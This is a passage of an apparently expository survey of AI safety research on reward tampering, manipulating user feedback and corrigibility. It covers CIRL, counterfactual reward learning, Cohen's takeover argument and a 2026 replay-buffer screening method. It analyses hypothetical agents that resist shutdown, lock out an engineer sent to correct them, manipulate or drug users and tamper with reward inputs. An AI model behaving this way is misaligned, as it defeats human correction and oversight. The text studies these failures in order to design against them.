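All of this depends on the likelihood. If it wrongly treats the expert and the fool as equally reliable, the agent may ask both and give their answers equal weight. Suppose the agent thinks each is right 90% of the time. The expert says "diamond", which raises the agent's belief that the user wants diamonds from 0.5 to 0.9. The fool says "rock", which brings it back to 0.5. The agent then collects rocks, because at even odds they are the easier way to earn reward.

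The robot can't learn whom to trust from experience alone, because it never observes $\Theta_*$ or the reward it is actually earning, and so can't check any answer. If the expert has said "diamond" a hundred times and the fool "rock" a hundred times, the user may want diamonds, with an honest expert and a useless fool, or may equally well want rocks, with an honest fool and an expert who always says "diamond". More answers of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. A designer could test the advisers on questions with known answers, but would have to assume that advisers who are reliable on those questions are also reliable about what the user wants. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the designer has to specify the likelihood.

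*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes the likelihood from a theory of human behaviour. A person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward function, which only the person knows, and the robot learns about it by watching what the person does. CIRL assumes that the person is roughly rational, so they are more likely to choose better actions but can make mistakes. This assumption is reasonable when a competent person is freely showing what they want, but it doesn't describe feedback from someone the robot has deceived or drugged.

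Nor do people's ordinary mistakes follow this pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could infer if it knew exactly what a person would do in every situation but not how rational the person was. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and the *planner* $p$ turns it into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. A user who always takes diamonds and leaves rocks could then be:

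- someone who wants diamonds and chooses well;
- someone who hates diamonds and always chooses the worst available action;
- someone who wants nothing in particular and takes diamonds whatever the reward function.

All three behave identically everywhere, so further observation can't distinguish them. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A robot that acts on its best guess therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the maximum possible.

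Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. A realistic account of a person has to include biases, forgetfulness and limited planning, all of which make it complicated. An account in which the person rationally wants exactly what they do needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is simpler. And reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an account with the opposite preferences that is about as simple as the original. (Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, so the argument assumes a "reasonable" language, and nobody has settled what that means.)

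This result still allows for robots to learn what people want. People judge one another to be irrational all the time, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour. A designer can build in assumptions of this kind, such as "the expert tells the truth" or "people usually avoid pain". According to the result, a robot can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, however much of it the robot sees.

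A newer approach changes how people answer instead of changing the likelihood. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried rewording the question people answer when they compare examples of behaviour, so that their answers would better fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. One wording encouraged people to judge by the change in expected reward, and the reward functions learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from a control group's answers. Another encouraged people to judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. This helped with larger sets of answers, but with smaller sets it made no difference or did harm. The method may reduce ordinary misunderstandings, but it doesn't help when someone ignores the question.

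### A sign error that no answer can correct

If the model is wrong, a direct learner may resist the people who try to correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small game. A robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 point or a risky plan worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the user knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with even odds, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot values the risky plan at 2 or 54.

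The faulty robot prefers the risky plan whatever $\theta$ is. It can learn only about $\theta$ from the user's orders, so no order changes its preference. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. Each of those games scores −50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game scored the maximum of 2 points, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path. A correct robot would treat the user's instruction to shut down as evidence that continuing is harmful. The faulty robot also treats it as evidence about $\theta$, but calculates that continuing is worth 54 and carries on. If the designer instead hard-codes obedience to the button, the user can order the safe plan and press the button if the robot disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9 points. But the faulty robot will take a path around the button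 if one exists, because it expects to gain by avoiding shutdown.

Earlier theorems by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues show that a robot that departs from its user's orders does no harm on average if its beliefs about the user's preferences are correct given the evidence. A sign error breaks that condition, so the theorems don't rule out such losses. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether these robots' treatment of shutdown as evidence about the user's preferences is a feature or a bug. It is a feature when the user has pressed the button by mistake and the robot's model is right, but a bug when the model is wrong, which is when people most need the button.

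Milli and colleagues proposed having the robot obey every order for a while and test whether its model predicts those orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps obeying permanently. This test would catch many errors, but Carey describes one it would miss. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action and always carries out the bad one. The robot correctly predicts that the user will choose "the action", so it passes the test and does harm from then on.

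*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent respects shutdown under four conditions. The agent must be able to shut down, and the human must not ask for shutdown when it isn't needed. The agent must also have access to what the human has observed, and be able to infer from its own observations any relevant hidden fact that the human knows. These conditions are hard to meet for a robot whose main purpose is to learn something that only the human knows.

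Carey would rather rely on a small piece of code that watches for shutdown commands, can override everything else, and is simple enough to verify. The robot would also need an incentive to keep that code working, even when its model is badly wrong. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its likelihood, so that people can correct it.

### What the user would have said

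The other way to build an uninfluenceable process is to base the reward function on the feedback the user *would have* given if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to maximize a reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the robot can't change it. If the function is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the robot can write one itself. But if it is the function the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the robot on, the robot again can't influence it. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what somebody would otherwise have written.

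This turns any learning process $\rho$ into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a default policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and each environment then determines how likely each reward function would have been under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The agent doesn't have to follow the safe policy. It only has to predict the feedback that would have resulted. In the 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper, it evaluates each possible plan as follows:

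1. It predicts the states $S_{1:m}$ and the feedback $D_{1:m}$ that the plan would lead to.
2. It uses this whole record to improve its estimate of the feedback $\tilde D_{1:m}$ that the safe policy would have received.
3. It gives $\tilde D_{1:m}$ to an ordinary reward model, which produces the parameters $\tilde\Theta = RM(\tilde D_{1:m})$.
4. It scores the states from its actual plan with the resulting function, $\sum_i R(S_i; \tilde\Theta)$.

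The diagram for this agent is a *twin network*, with one copy of most nodes for what actually happens and another for what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward depends on the actual states, which result from the agent's actions, and on the counterfactual reward function, which results from the safe policy's actions. No arrow runs from the agent's actual actions into the counterfactual copy. The feedback the agent actually receives can affect its reward only by informing its later actions, so here too its only incentive is to make the feedback more informative.

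Suppose the expert has told the robot that the user wants diamonds, and the safe policy never visits the fool. The counterfactual function then rewards only diamonds, so in the two-action model the robot tries to get diamonds and has no reason to visit the fool. This works even though the reward model treats both advisers as equally reliable, because the counterfactual feedback includes nothing from the fool. If the safe policy did visit the fool after the expert, the robot would optimize for rocks, and later good advice couldn't correct this.

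So the designer no longer has to specify how far to trust each adviser but does have to supply a policy that leads to good feedback, which may be easier. Everitt and Hutter suggest training this policy in a sandboxed simulation to reasonable but below-human competence, so that it is too weak to manipulate anyone. The agent can also learn much of what it needs by visiting both advisers and observing what each one says. If the same causes produce feedback in the actual and the counterfactual case, it can then predict what they would have said. A direct learner can make the same observations but can't determine from them which adviser is right.

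Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small board, where an agent walks to a parent to ask about its career. Money pays 10 under the banker's function, a stethoscope pays 1 under the doctor's, and every step costs 0.1. Until the agent has asked, it gives each function even odds. The mother stands farther away than the father. The safe policy goes to the mother, so the counterfactual agent optimizes whatever she would say, and the experimenters counted her answer as correct. They trained each agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The average rewards under the correct function were:

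| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary learner | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four pairs are equally likely | asks the father | 2.45 | asks the mother | 5.0 |
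| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | asks the father | 5.2 | asks the father | 5.2 |

The ordinary learner asks a pointless question when the answer will raise its expected reward and avoids asking when the answer will lower it. If it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it values staying undecided at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it takes the money without asking. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer, although his answer is wrong half the time. The experiment shows that counterfactual learning removes these incentives when the agent already knows how the parents behave, but it doesn't test whether an agent could predict a real person's counterfactual feedback.

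### Unwelcome questions and ignored corrections

An agent that can't change the user's answer may still use excessive pressure to get it. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. In the ten-action calculation, the expert's answer was worth 0.625 points to the robot. With a thousand actions, the answer would be worth about 124 points, so the robot would have a reason to put much more pressure on the expert.

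A direct learner has some protection against this, because it tries to satisfy the user's whole reward function. If that function gives a large negative reward for interrogation, the robot will ask politely or not at all. But this works only if the designer has included functions that penalize interrogation among those the robot considers. A robot that thinks its user cares only about rocks and diamonds would see no reason to avoid interrogation except the time it takes. The counterfactual agent has a similar gap, because it would not know that the user objects to interrogation unless the objection would have come up under the safe policy.

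Both designs can also ignore a genuine correction. A direct learner learns nothing from feedback it judges uninformative. That is right for the fool's feedback, but if the likelihood is wrong, the agent might judge an expert's feedback the same way. A counterfactual agent can ignore feedback even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose the safe policy would have collected a few diamonds, but the robot actually fills the building with them and the user tells it to stop. The user would have had no reason to say this under the safe policy, so the function the robot is optimizing still rewards more diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent would have accepted the correction.

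Armstrong and colleagues accept that this is a limitation. They write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer of an uninfluenceable process must work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. An agent may also need a lot of computation to consider what it would learn in every possible future, or what would have happened under another policy.

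### Preferences that the agent changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the user has one fixed set of preferences for the agent to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the agent's actions can change the user's state of mind, which determines how the user rates everything that happens.

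In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates seeing them at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes them. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will always show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later ratings outweigh the first. A system that uses Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone. But if Bob already believes the theories when this second system first learns his preferences, it will work to keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

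Carroll and colleagues also consider using the preferences the person would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing. This closely resembles a counterfactual reward function with inaction as the safe policy. It works well for Bob, who would soon stop believing in conspiracies if left alone. But it goes wrong for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it, so the system scores the future by that ambition and pushes him to become a poet. Becoming a poet changes his preferences. He finds that he dislikes the life, and by his new preferences every further step of it is worth −10.

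Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives, and each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. This allows a tutor to change its pupil, provided the pupil would approve both before and after. For Bob, though, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, because his preferences in his two states of mind conflict over everything else. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective settles which of a person's changing preferences should count, but they note that people help one another acceptably without having settled it.

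Preferences may also depend on how somebody asks about them. *Constructive Alignment* draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often form a preference while answering a question instead of recalling one they already had. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. A robot that can choose between the two descriptions can influence the answer, much as the child could by choosing which parent to ask. A direct learner whose likelihood accurately described this effect could correct for it, but only if the person has a preference that doesn't depend on the wording.

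## One agent that combines the designs

Belief-based reward works only if the reward function hasn't been tampered with, while current-reward-function optimization depends on untampered inputs. An appendix to the 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper combines the two designs in one agent. At time $k$, the agent scores each future time $t$ by $R(B^k_t; \Theta_k)$, which applies its current reward function to the beliefs its current world model would form. The agent is TI-ignoring about both the reward function and the world model.

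### Four routes on one diagram

This example puts everything the agent could corrupt on one board: the rock parameter's square, the squares that tape pictures to the lens, the fool, and a way to delete the concept of tape from the world model. Here $M_t$ is the predictive model at time $t$, $\Theta^O_t$ is the camera's condition, and $D_t$ is the feedback. For each kind of tampering, the table shows the path that would give the agent an incentive to tamper and the missing arrows that block that path.

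| What the agent corrupts | Path to reward | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$ | No arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the rewards, which use $\Theta_1$, or to $A_2$ |
| Feedback that trains the function | $A_1 \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$ | The same two missing arrows |
| Predictive model | $A_1 \rightarrow M_2 \rightarrow B_2 \rightarrow R_2$ | No arrow from $M_2$ to the beliefs, which $M_1$ forms, or to $A_2$ |
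| Camera | $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$ | No arrow from $O_2$ to $R_2$, but $O_2 \rightarrow B_2 \rightarrow R_2$ remains |

The appendix makes the first row's conclusion too easy to establish, because in its equations $\Theta_2$ depends only on $\Theta_1$ and the intended reward function, so the agent can't change it. The paper's main text does let the agent's actions affect $\Theta_2$. Adding an arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ creates a path that ends at $\Theta_2$, so the conclusion still holds.

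The camera row must still have a complete path to reward, because an agent whose beliefs ignored its observations would never find out where the diamonds are. The diagram therefore can't prove that this agent will leave its lens alone. That depends on whether its model includes tape and on how its reward function treats beliefs, since rewarding the agent only at 90% confidence gave it a small reason to blur its lens. Everitt and Hutter say that belief-based reward solves input tampering only if the reward function can tell from the beliefs whether the task is done.

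The feedback row covers only feedback that trains the reward function. If the function rewards the user's approval, the path $A_1 \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow B_2 \rightarrow R_2$ is open. Accurate beliefs don't close it, because if the agent drugs the user into approving, its belief that the user approves is correct.

### Adding a learner that the user can replace

The combined agent still has no reason to seek good advice, so a designer might add uninfluenceable learning. Everitt and Hutter say the designs are compatible, but a direct learner's intended task then has to be a function of the agent's beliefs.

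The direct learner described earlier maximizes $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is what the user wants and $S_t$ is the true state of the world. A robot with a camera never has access to $S_t$, only a belief about it. If its model keeps a list of possible diamond positions with their probabilities, it can average the reward over the list. If its belief is the internal activity of a neural network, there may be no such list, and $\Theta_*$ has to determine how good each pattern of activity is. Users want a diamond in the goal area and have no opinions about patterns of activity, so somebody has to decide how much reward a robot gets when it is 80% sure it has delivered one. The reward might be 0.8, or it might be zero until the robot has checked.

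The translation can also go out of date when further training rearranges the model's internal numbers. $\Theta_*$ then describes the user's unchanged preferences in terms of the old model.

A direct learner can also be wrong in a way that no feedback corrects, like Carey's robot with the sign error. The user then needs to replace the learning process itself. The process in use at time $k$, $L_k$, turns a record of feedback into a reward function. The agent should score futures with the function it expects $L_k$ to produce, so that it gains nothing by installing a process that produces higher rewards. Everitt and Hutter also suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the process. It then takes into account what it would learn under $L_k$, but plans as if nobody will replace $L_k$.

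Suppose a faulty learning process has convinced the robot that its user wants rocks, and an engineer arrives to install a better process. The robot has ten actions and can use the first to lock the door. The values are the same as for the expert's visit. A robot that is TI-considering about its learning process values opening the door at 1 and locking it at 9, so it locks the engineer out. A TI-ignoring robot values them at 10 and 9, so it lets the engineer in. The engineer could then install a process that always returns the current reward function, which would turn the robot into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent whose reward function people can edit directly.

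The designer has to decide which messages count as feedback and which replace the process. If "stop collecting rocks" arrives as feedback, the faulty process interprets it and may discard it, whereas an edit to the process takes effect. The robot also has no reason to keep the engineer's access working.

### Freezing a variable or hiding it

Everitt and Hutter find that all their designs except history-based reward use one or both of two strategies. The first is to judge the future with the current version of something the agent could change. The combined agent does this with its reward function, world model and learning process. The second is to make reward depend on a hidden variable that the agent can't affect, such as what the user wants or what the user would have said under a safe policy.

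Optimizing the current reward function makes the agent time-inconsistent, so the designer must choose between an agent that resists changes to its reward function (TI-considering) and one that takes no care to prevent accidental changes (TI-ignoring). The designer may make this choice unintentionally when picking a learning algorithm. According to analyses that Everitt and Hutter cite, Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering.

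A hidden variable lets the agent plan for corrections it hasn't yet received, but someone has to specify how the variable relates to what the agent sees. Planning this way also takes more computation, because the agent has to consider what it would learn under each plan. If an adviser could give either of two answers at each of ten steps, a single plan could lead to 1,024 sequences of answers.

An agent that combines everything pays both prices. It freezes the learning process, and what that process tries to learn is hidden.

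### How a blocked route reopens

Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and some of these assumptions could easily be false. The first is that the reward function is private. Suppose the board has one diamond and three rocks, as in the original gridworld, and a neighbouring robot can read the agent's parameters. The robot will bring two extra diamonds to the goal area if the agent's rock parameter is +1. This creates a path from $\Theta_2$ through the robot's behaviour to the diamonds.

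The TI-ignoring agent handles this bargain badly. It plans to flip the parameter, accept the two diamonds and keep avoiding rocks, which would leave three diamonds and no rocks, for a score of 3 per step instead of 1. But after the flip it will collect the rocks too, and by the original function three diamonds and three rocks are worth 0. A TI-considering agent would foresee this and decline. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't foresee it because of the same property that stops it from resisting correction.

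Privacy matters for a different reason when several agents work near one another. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* points out that an agent may gain by manipulating a second agent's reward function, because this changes what the second agent does. Freezing the first agent's own reward function doesn't remove that incentive, because the second agent's parameters are still part of the first agent's environment, like a switch that makes a machine deliver diamonds.

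The second assumption is that the reward function carries no information about the world. Everitt and Hutter note that a TI-considering agent might change its function because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. For instance, if a storeroom is unlocked only while the user is in the building, the agent could find out whether it is unlocked by flipping a parameter and seeing whether anyone comes to flip it back. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this incentive if it plans as though it will never look at its later parameters. A direct learner can have a similar incentive, since it may press its user for feedback to learn where the diamonds are rather than what the user wants.

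Belief-based reward complicates the third assumption, that reward depends only on the state of the world. If the agent can see its own parameter squares, its beliefs may include the parameters. A reward function that takes those beliefs as input could then accidentally reward the agent for having a particular parameter setting. This would be easy to spot in a labelled list of beliefs but hard in a neural network.

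Finally, the analysis assumes separate time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations. The agent can't tamper with $\Theta_k$ only because $\Theta_k$ comes before the action $A_k$. On a real computer, comparing plans takes time, so a planning program that can write to the memory holding the parameters could change the present reward function before it finishes comparing. Similarly, a program that can write to the memory holding its beliefs can change them directly, without fooling the camera.

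### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a general argument that advanced agents will corrupt their rewards. In its central example, which Cohen explains in an interview (Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), a magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

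Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received. Reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test them by showing the camera a piece of paper with a different number on it. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that it should control what the camera records and prevent anyone from interfering. In Cohen's view, that means taking over the world if it can. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) contains an earlier version of the ambiguity: if nobody has ever tampered with a computer's memory, past rewards fit equally well with reward being what an operator gives or what the computer has stored.

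In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the argument's six premises. They apply differently to a combined agent that has a finished reward function and to one that must learn its function from people:

| Premise | Finished reward function | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from | It has nothing to guess about reward, because it can query the function | Holds |
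| It rationally weighs the costs and benefits of learning | Holds for facts about the world, but it has nothing to learn about its goal | Holds for a direct learner |
| It has no strong bias against "reward is what the camera sees" | Doesn't arise | Depends on what the designer builds in |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Doesn't arise | Fails for the counterfactual agent |
| If no theory rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough options probably can | Unaffected | Unaffected |
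| An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The last two premises concern what an agent can do, and none of these designs makes an agent less capable. If the function is finished and correctly reads the agent's beliefs, the argument fails at the start. Cohen comes close to accepting this when discussing people, saying that if goals are written directly into a brain, there is no incoming information about those goals to intervene in.

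Cohen's essay also objects to current-reward-function optimization. It argues that such an agent would build other agents to gain power and feed it high-scoring observations. It also argues that Everitt and Hutter's remedy requires a known environment, so people would have to write a perfect world model by hand. The second objection is too strong, because Everitt and Hutter let the agent learn its model and explicitly discuss unknown environments. But the design does need a reward function that reads the learned model correctly. If nobody can write one, people have to teach it with ratings, and the problem of the magic box returns, because a high rating might mean that there is a diamond in the goal area, that the rater saw something like a diamond, or only that somebody pressed a button.

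Labelled examples of tampering don't fully resolve this. The interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis can still fit the correction if it is changed to "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button that cancels it". Enough corrections might make that hypothesis so complicated that an agent would discard it, and Cohen would like someone to investigate this.

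How complicated the camera hypothesis looks also depends on what else the agent knows. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a computer on Earth. A robot that already understands cameras and computers needs to add very little to its model to represent the camera hypothesis. The designer of a direct learner could exclude that hypothesis by restricting the learner to reward functions about diamonds and rocks. The third premise would then fail, but the designer would first have to identify diamonds in the robot's model, which was the original difficulty.

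The fourth premise does not hold for the counterfactual agent, because its safe policy never holds paper in front of the camera and the agent therefore cannot learn by experiment which hypothesis is right. Cohen expects it to maximize a weighted average of the two. Suppose it gives each a probability of one half. It can raise the number on the box to 0.9 with honest work, or to 0.85 if it also uses resources to secure a piece of paper with 1 written on it. Honest work alone is worth 0.9 under either hypothesis. Doing both is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925, so the agent does its job and also tampers. This is much better than tampering alone, and Cohen thinks there is a chance that this kind of agent would be safe.

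The same essay calls reward function tampering a phantom problem for agents with a world model, because an agent that knows its reward function doesn't need to model it and so won't plan to change it. This fairly describes the TI-ignoring agent, but a TI-considering agent does model its reward function, because it needs to predict its own later behaviour.

### An action that rewires every later reward

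Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result that could seem to rule out the combined agent. The agent in the proof can't see the whole state of the world and plans with beliefs about it. One of its actions, REWIRE, permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$ that is more than twice the largest genuine reward. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, rewiring is worth

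$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma},$$

and it is the best action whatever the agent believes. If genuine rewards go up to 1, the constant is 2.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, rewiring is worth 21 and honest work at most 10. The proof also works for an agent that plans with its complete history.

But this agent adds up rewards as they arrive. It uses its beliefs to choose actions, not to compute reward. The combined agent would judge the future after REWIRE by applying its present reward function to its beliefs about diamonds. It wouldn't count the 2.1, so REWIRE would only waste a step. Nayebi's result shows that holding beliefs about the world isn't enough to prevent tampering. The agent must also score those beliefs with a function that the action can't replace.

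The incentive to avoid shutdown does carry over to the combined agent. Shutdown brings a reward of 0 from then on, so an agent avoids it whenever carrying on is worth more. The combined agent ignores future changes to its reward function, but a robot that is switched off delivers no diamonds, which is a loss under its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter took the idea of TI-ignoring agents from work on interruption, so a designer could try to make the agent ignore shutdown in the same way. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues more generally that an agent that sees no corrective value in human intervention gains by making it less likely. An agent that is uncertain of its goal may prefer to defer to its overseers if its uncertainty is well calibrated and they are rational enough.

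Nayebi proposes giving an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. This gives the agent a positive reason to defer, which the combined agent lacks. But somebody has to measure honesty and irreversibility accurately enough to base rewards on them, and Nayebi acknowledges that the risk then lies in how good those measurements are.

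### Good incentives and a bad reward function

An agent with a clear camera, accurate beliefs and a reward function that nobody has altered can still exploit a mistake in that function. Everitt and Hutter state that their designs don't supply a good reward function. They also leave out side effects, goals that an agent pursues for their own sake, and tasks that change over time.

Their analysis also covers only outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one), not inner alignment (whether the trained network pursues that objective). The diagrams describe an agent that maximizes its stated score, but a network trained on that score may do something else. It could learn to walk over parameter squares for no benefit, or fail to use an opportunity that the diagram leaves open. The next step Everitt and Hutter proposed is to turn the designs into practical learning algorithms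 and test them in environments where tampering is possible.

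## A 2026 experiment with deep reinforcement learning agents

In DeepMind's 2019 test on the board with movable words, Everitt and colleagues found that the current-reward-function agent earned less reward than a standard agent but did the user's task better. Anyone comparing only the rewards would have picked the wrong agent. Such tests therefore need a second score, hidden from the agents, that measures how well they do the intended task.

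The 2019 agent's problem was easy because it could read the current rule off the board and had a value function for each of the two possible rules. Most reinforcement learning agents have no such access and must learn from the rewards they receive. Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski adapted the principle to these agents in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

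### Screening experiences before learning from them

Many agents keep their experiences in a memory called a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Each experience, or *transition*, consists of a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. Suppose such an agent flips the rock parameter while exploring and then pushes in a rock. The buffer now contains a transition that pairs a rock with a high reward, and after enough training on it the agent prefers rocks. The agent never compared a future with tampering to a future without it, so current-reward-function optimization had no decision to change.

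Opryshko and colleagues create such a decision by having the agent screen its experiences. They call the method modification-considering value learning, or MCVL. The agent trains a reward model to predict the rewards it observes. When a new transition $T$ brings a reward noticeably different from the prediction, the agent runs a check:

1. It copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one on the existing buffer and the other with $T$ added. The results are forecasts of the policy it would follow without $T$, $\pi^0$, and with $T$, $\pi^+$.
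2. It tries out both policies from the same starting states and scores each run of $n$ steps by
$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\, \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\, \hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\, \hat q_n,$$
where $\hat r_t$ is the reward that the model predicts at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\hat q_n$ is the value function's estimate of the reward still to come after the run ends. The average over several runs is $\hat J(\pi)$.
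3. It stores $T$ if $\hat J(\pi^+) \ge \hat J(\pi^0)$. Otherwise it discards $T$ and starts a new episode.

The agent scores both futures with its current reward model and value function, regardless of what it would value after learning from $T$. Between checks, the reward model and value function keep learning from the transitions in the buffer.

In the study's version of rocks and diamonds, a diamond earns 1 per step and a rock −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. If the agent flips the switch and pushes in a rock, it observes 10 instead of the −1 it expected, which triggers a check. The copy that trains on this transition learns to seek the switch and the rock, while the other copy seeks the diamond. If each policy needs 10 of 30 simulated steps to get its object into the goal area, the rock policy scores about −20 and the diamond policy about 20 (ignoring discounting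 and the final value estimate), so the agent discards the transition.

Like the TI-considering agent, this agent predicts how its later behaviour would change and judges the result by its present standards, but it doesn't choose its actions that way. It explores like an ordinary learner and may well flip the switch, but then decides not to learn from what happened.

The forecast has to run long enough for the policy to change noticeably. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policies before and after a single training step, this did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step hardly alters the policy. By the time the policy changes noticeably, the agent has already learned to value the hack, so its current estimates no longer rate the hack poorly. They therefore ran the forecasts for 500 to 7,500 training steps in the gridworlds and 10,000 on the simulated robots.

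Giving a suspicious transition a large negative reward also worked less well than discarding it. The penalties built up in the buffer and taught both copies to avoid the hack, so the forecasts no longer showed where the next such transition would lead.

### The 2ε guarantee

Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the return that a policy would really earn under the intended reward function. Suppose the agent's estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for the two policies it compares. Then the acceptance rule has two properties:

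- If learning from $T$ would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, the agent rejects $T$.
- If learning from $T$ would raise the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, the agent accepts $T$.

The factor of 2 arises because both estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the policy without $T$ truly earns 10, so its estimate lies between 9 and 11:

| True return with $T$ | Possible estimates with $T$ | Decision |
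|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 to 8 | always rejects |
| 8.5 | 7.5 to 9.5 | may accept a loss of 1.5 |
| 11.5 | 10.5 to 12.5 | may reject a gain of 1.5 |
| 13 | 12 to 14 | always accepts |

In practice the uncertain zone is probably narrower. The agent scores both policies with the same networks from the same starting states, so many errors affect both estimates equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

How large $\varepsilon$ can get depends on the largest error in the reward model, $\varepsilon_R$, and the largest error in the value function, $\varepsilon_Q$. If the agent simulates the world perfectly and averages over enough runs, then

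$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q.$$

For most of the gridworlds, the study used $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, which makes the bound about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. If the reward model is never off by more than 0.05 and the value function is never off by more than 2, then $\varepsilon \le 1.2$. The agent would then reject every transition that would lower the return by more than about 2.4 points. Returns range from −20 to 20.

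But these are worst-case errors over all states and actions. If the reward model misjudges a single situation by 1 point, the bound rises above 16, and the guarantee covers only losses of more than 32 points. The errors are also measured against the intended reward, which the agent never observes. So the theorem shows that screening works when the agent's estimate of what the user wants is already nearly right, but experiments are needed to test whether it is.

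### Seven tasks and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced two of the study's boards, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. A third, Rocks and Diamonds, comes from Everitt and Hutter. Opryshko and colleagues added their own board and three standard robot simulations, to which they attached undeserved bonuses.

| Task | What the user wants | What else raises the observed reward |
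|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move a box upward | pressing a cell that pays 5, by way of arrows that move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | crossing the cell when no supervisor is there to punish it |
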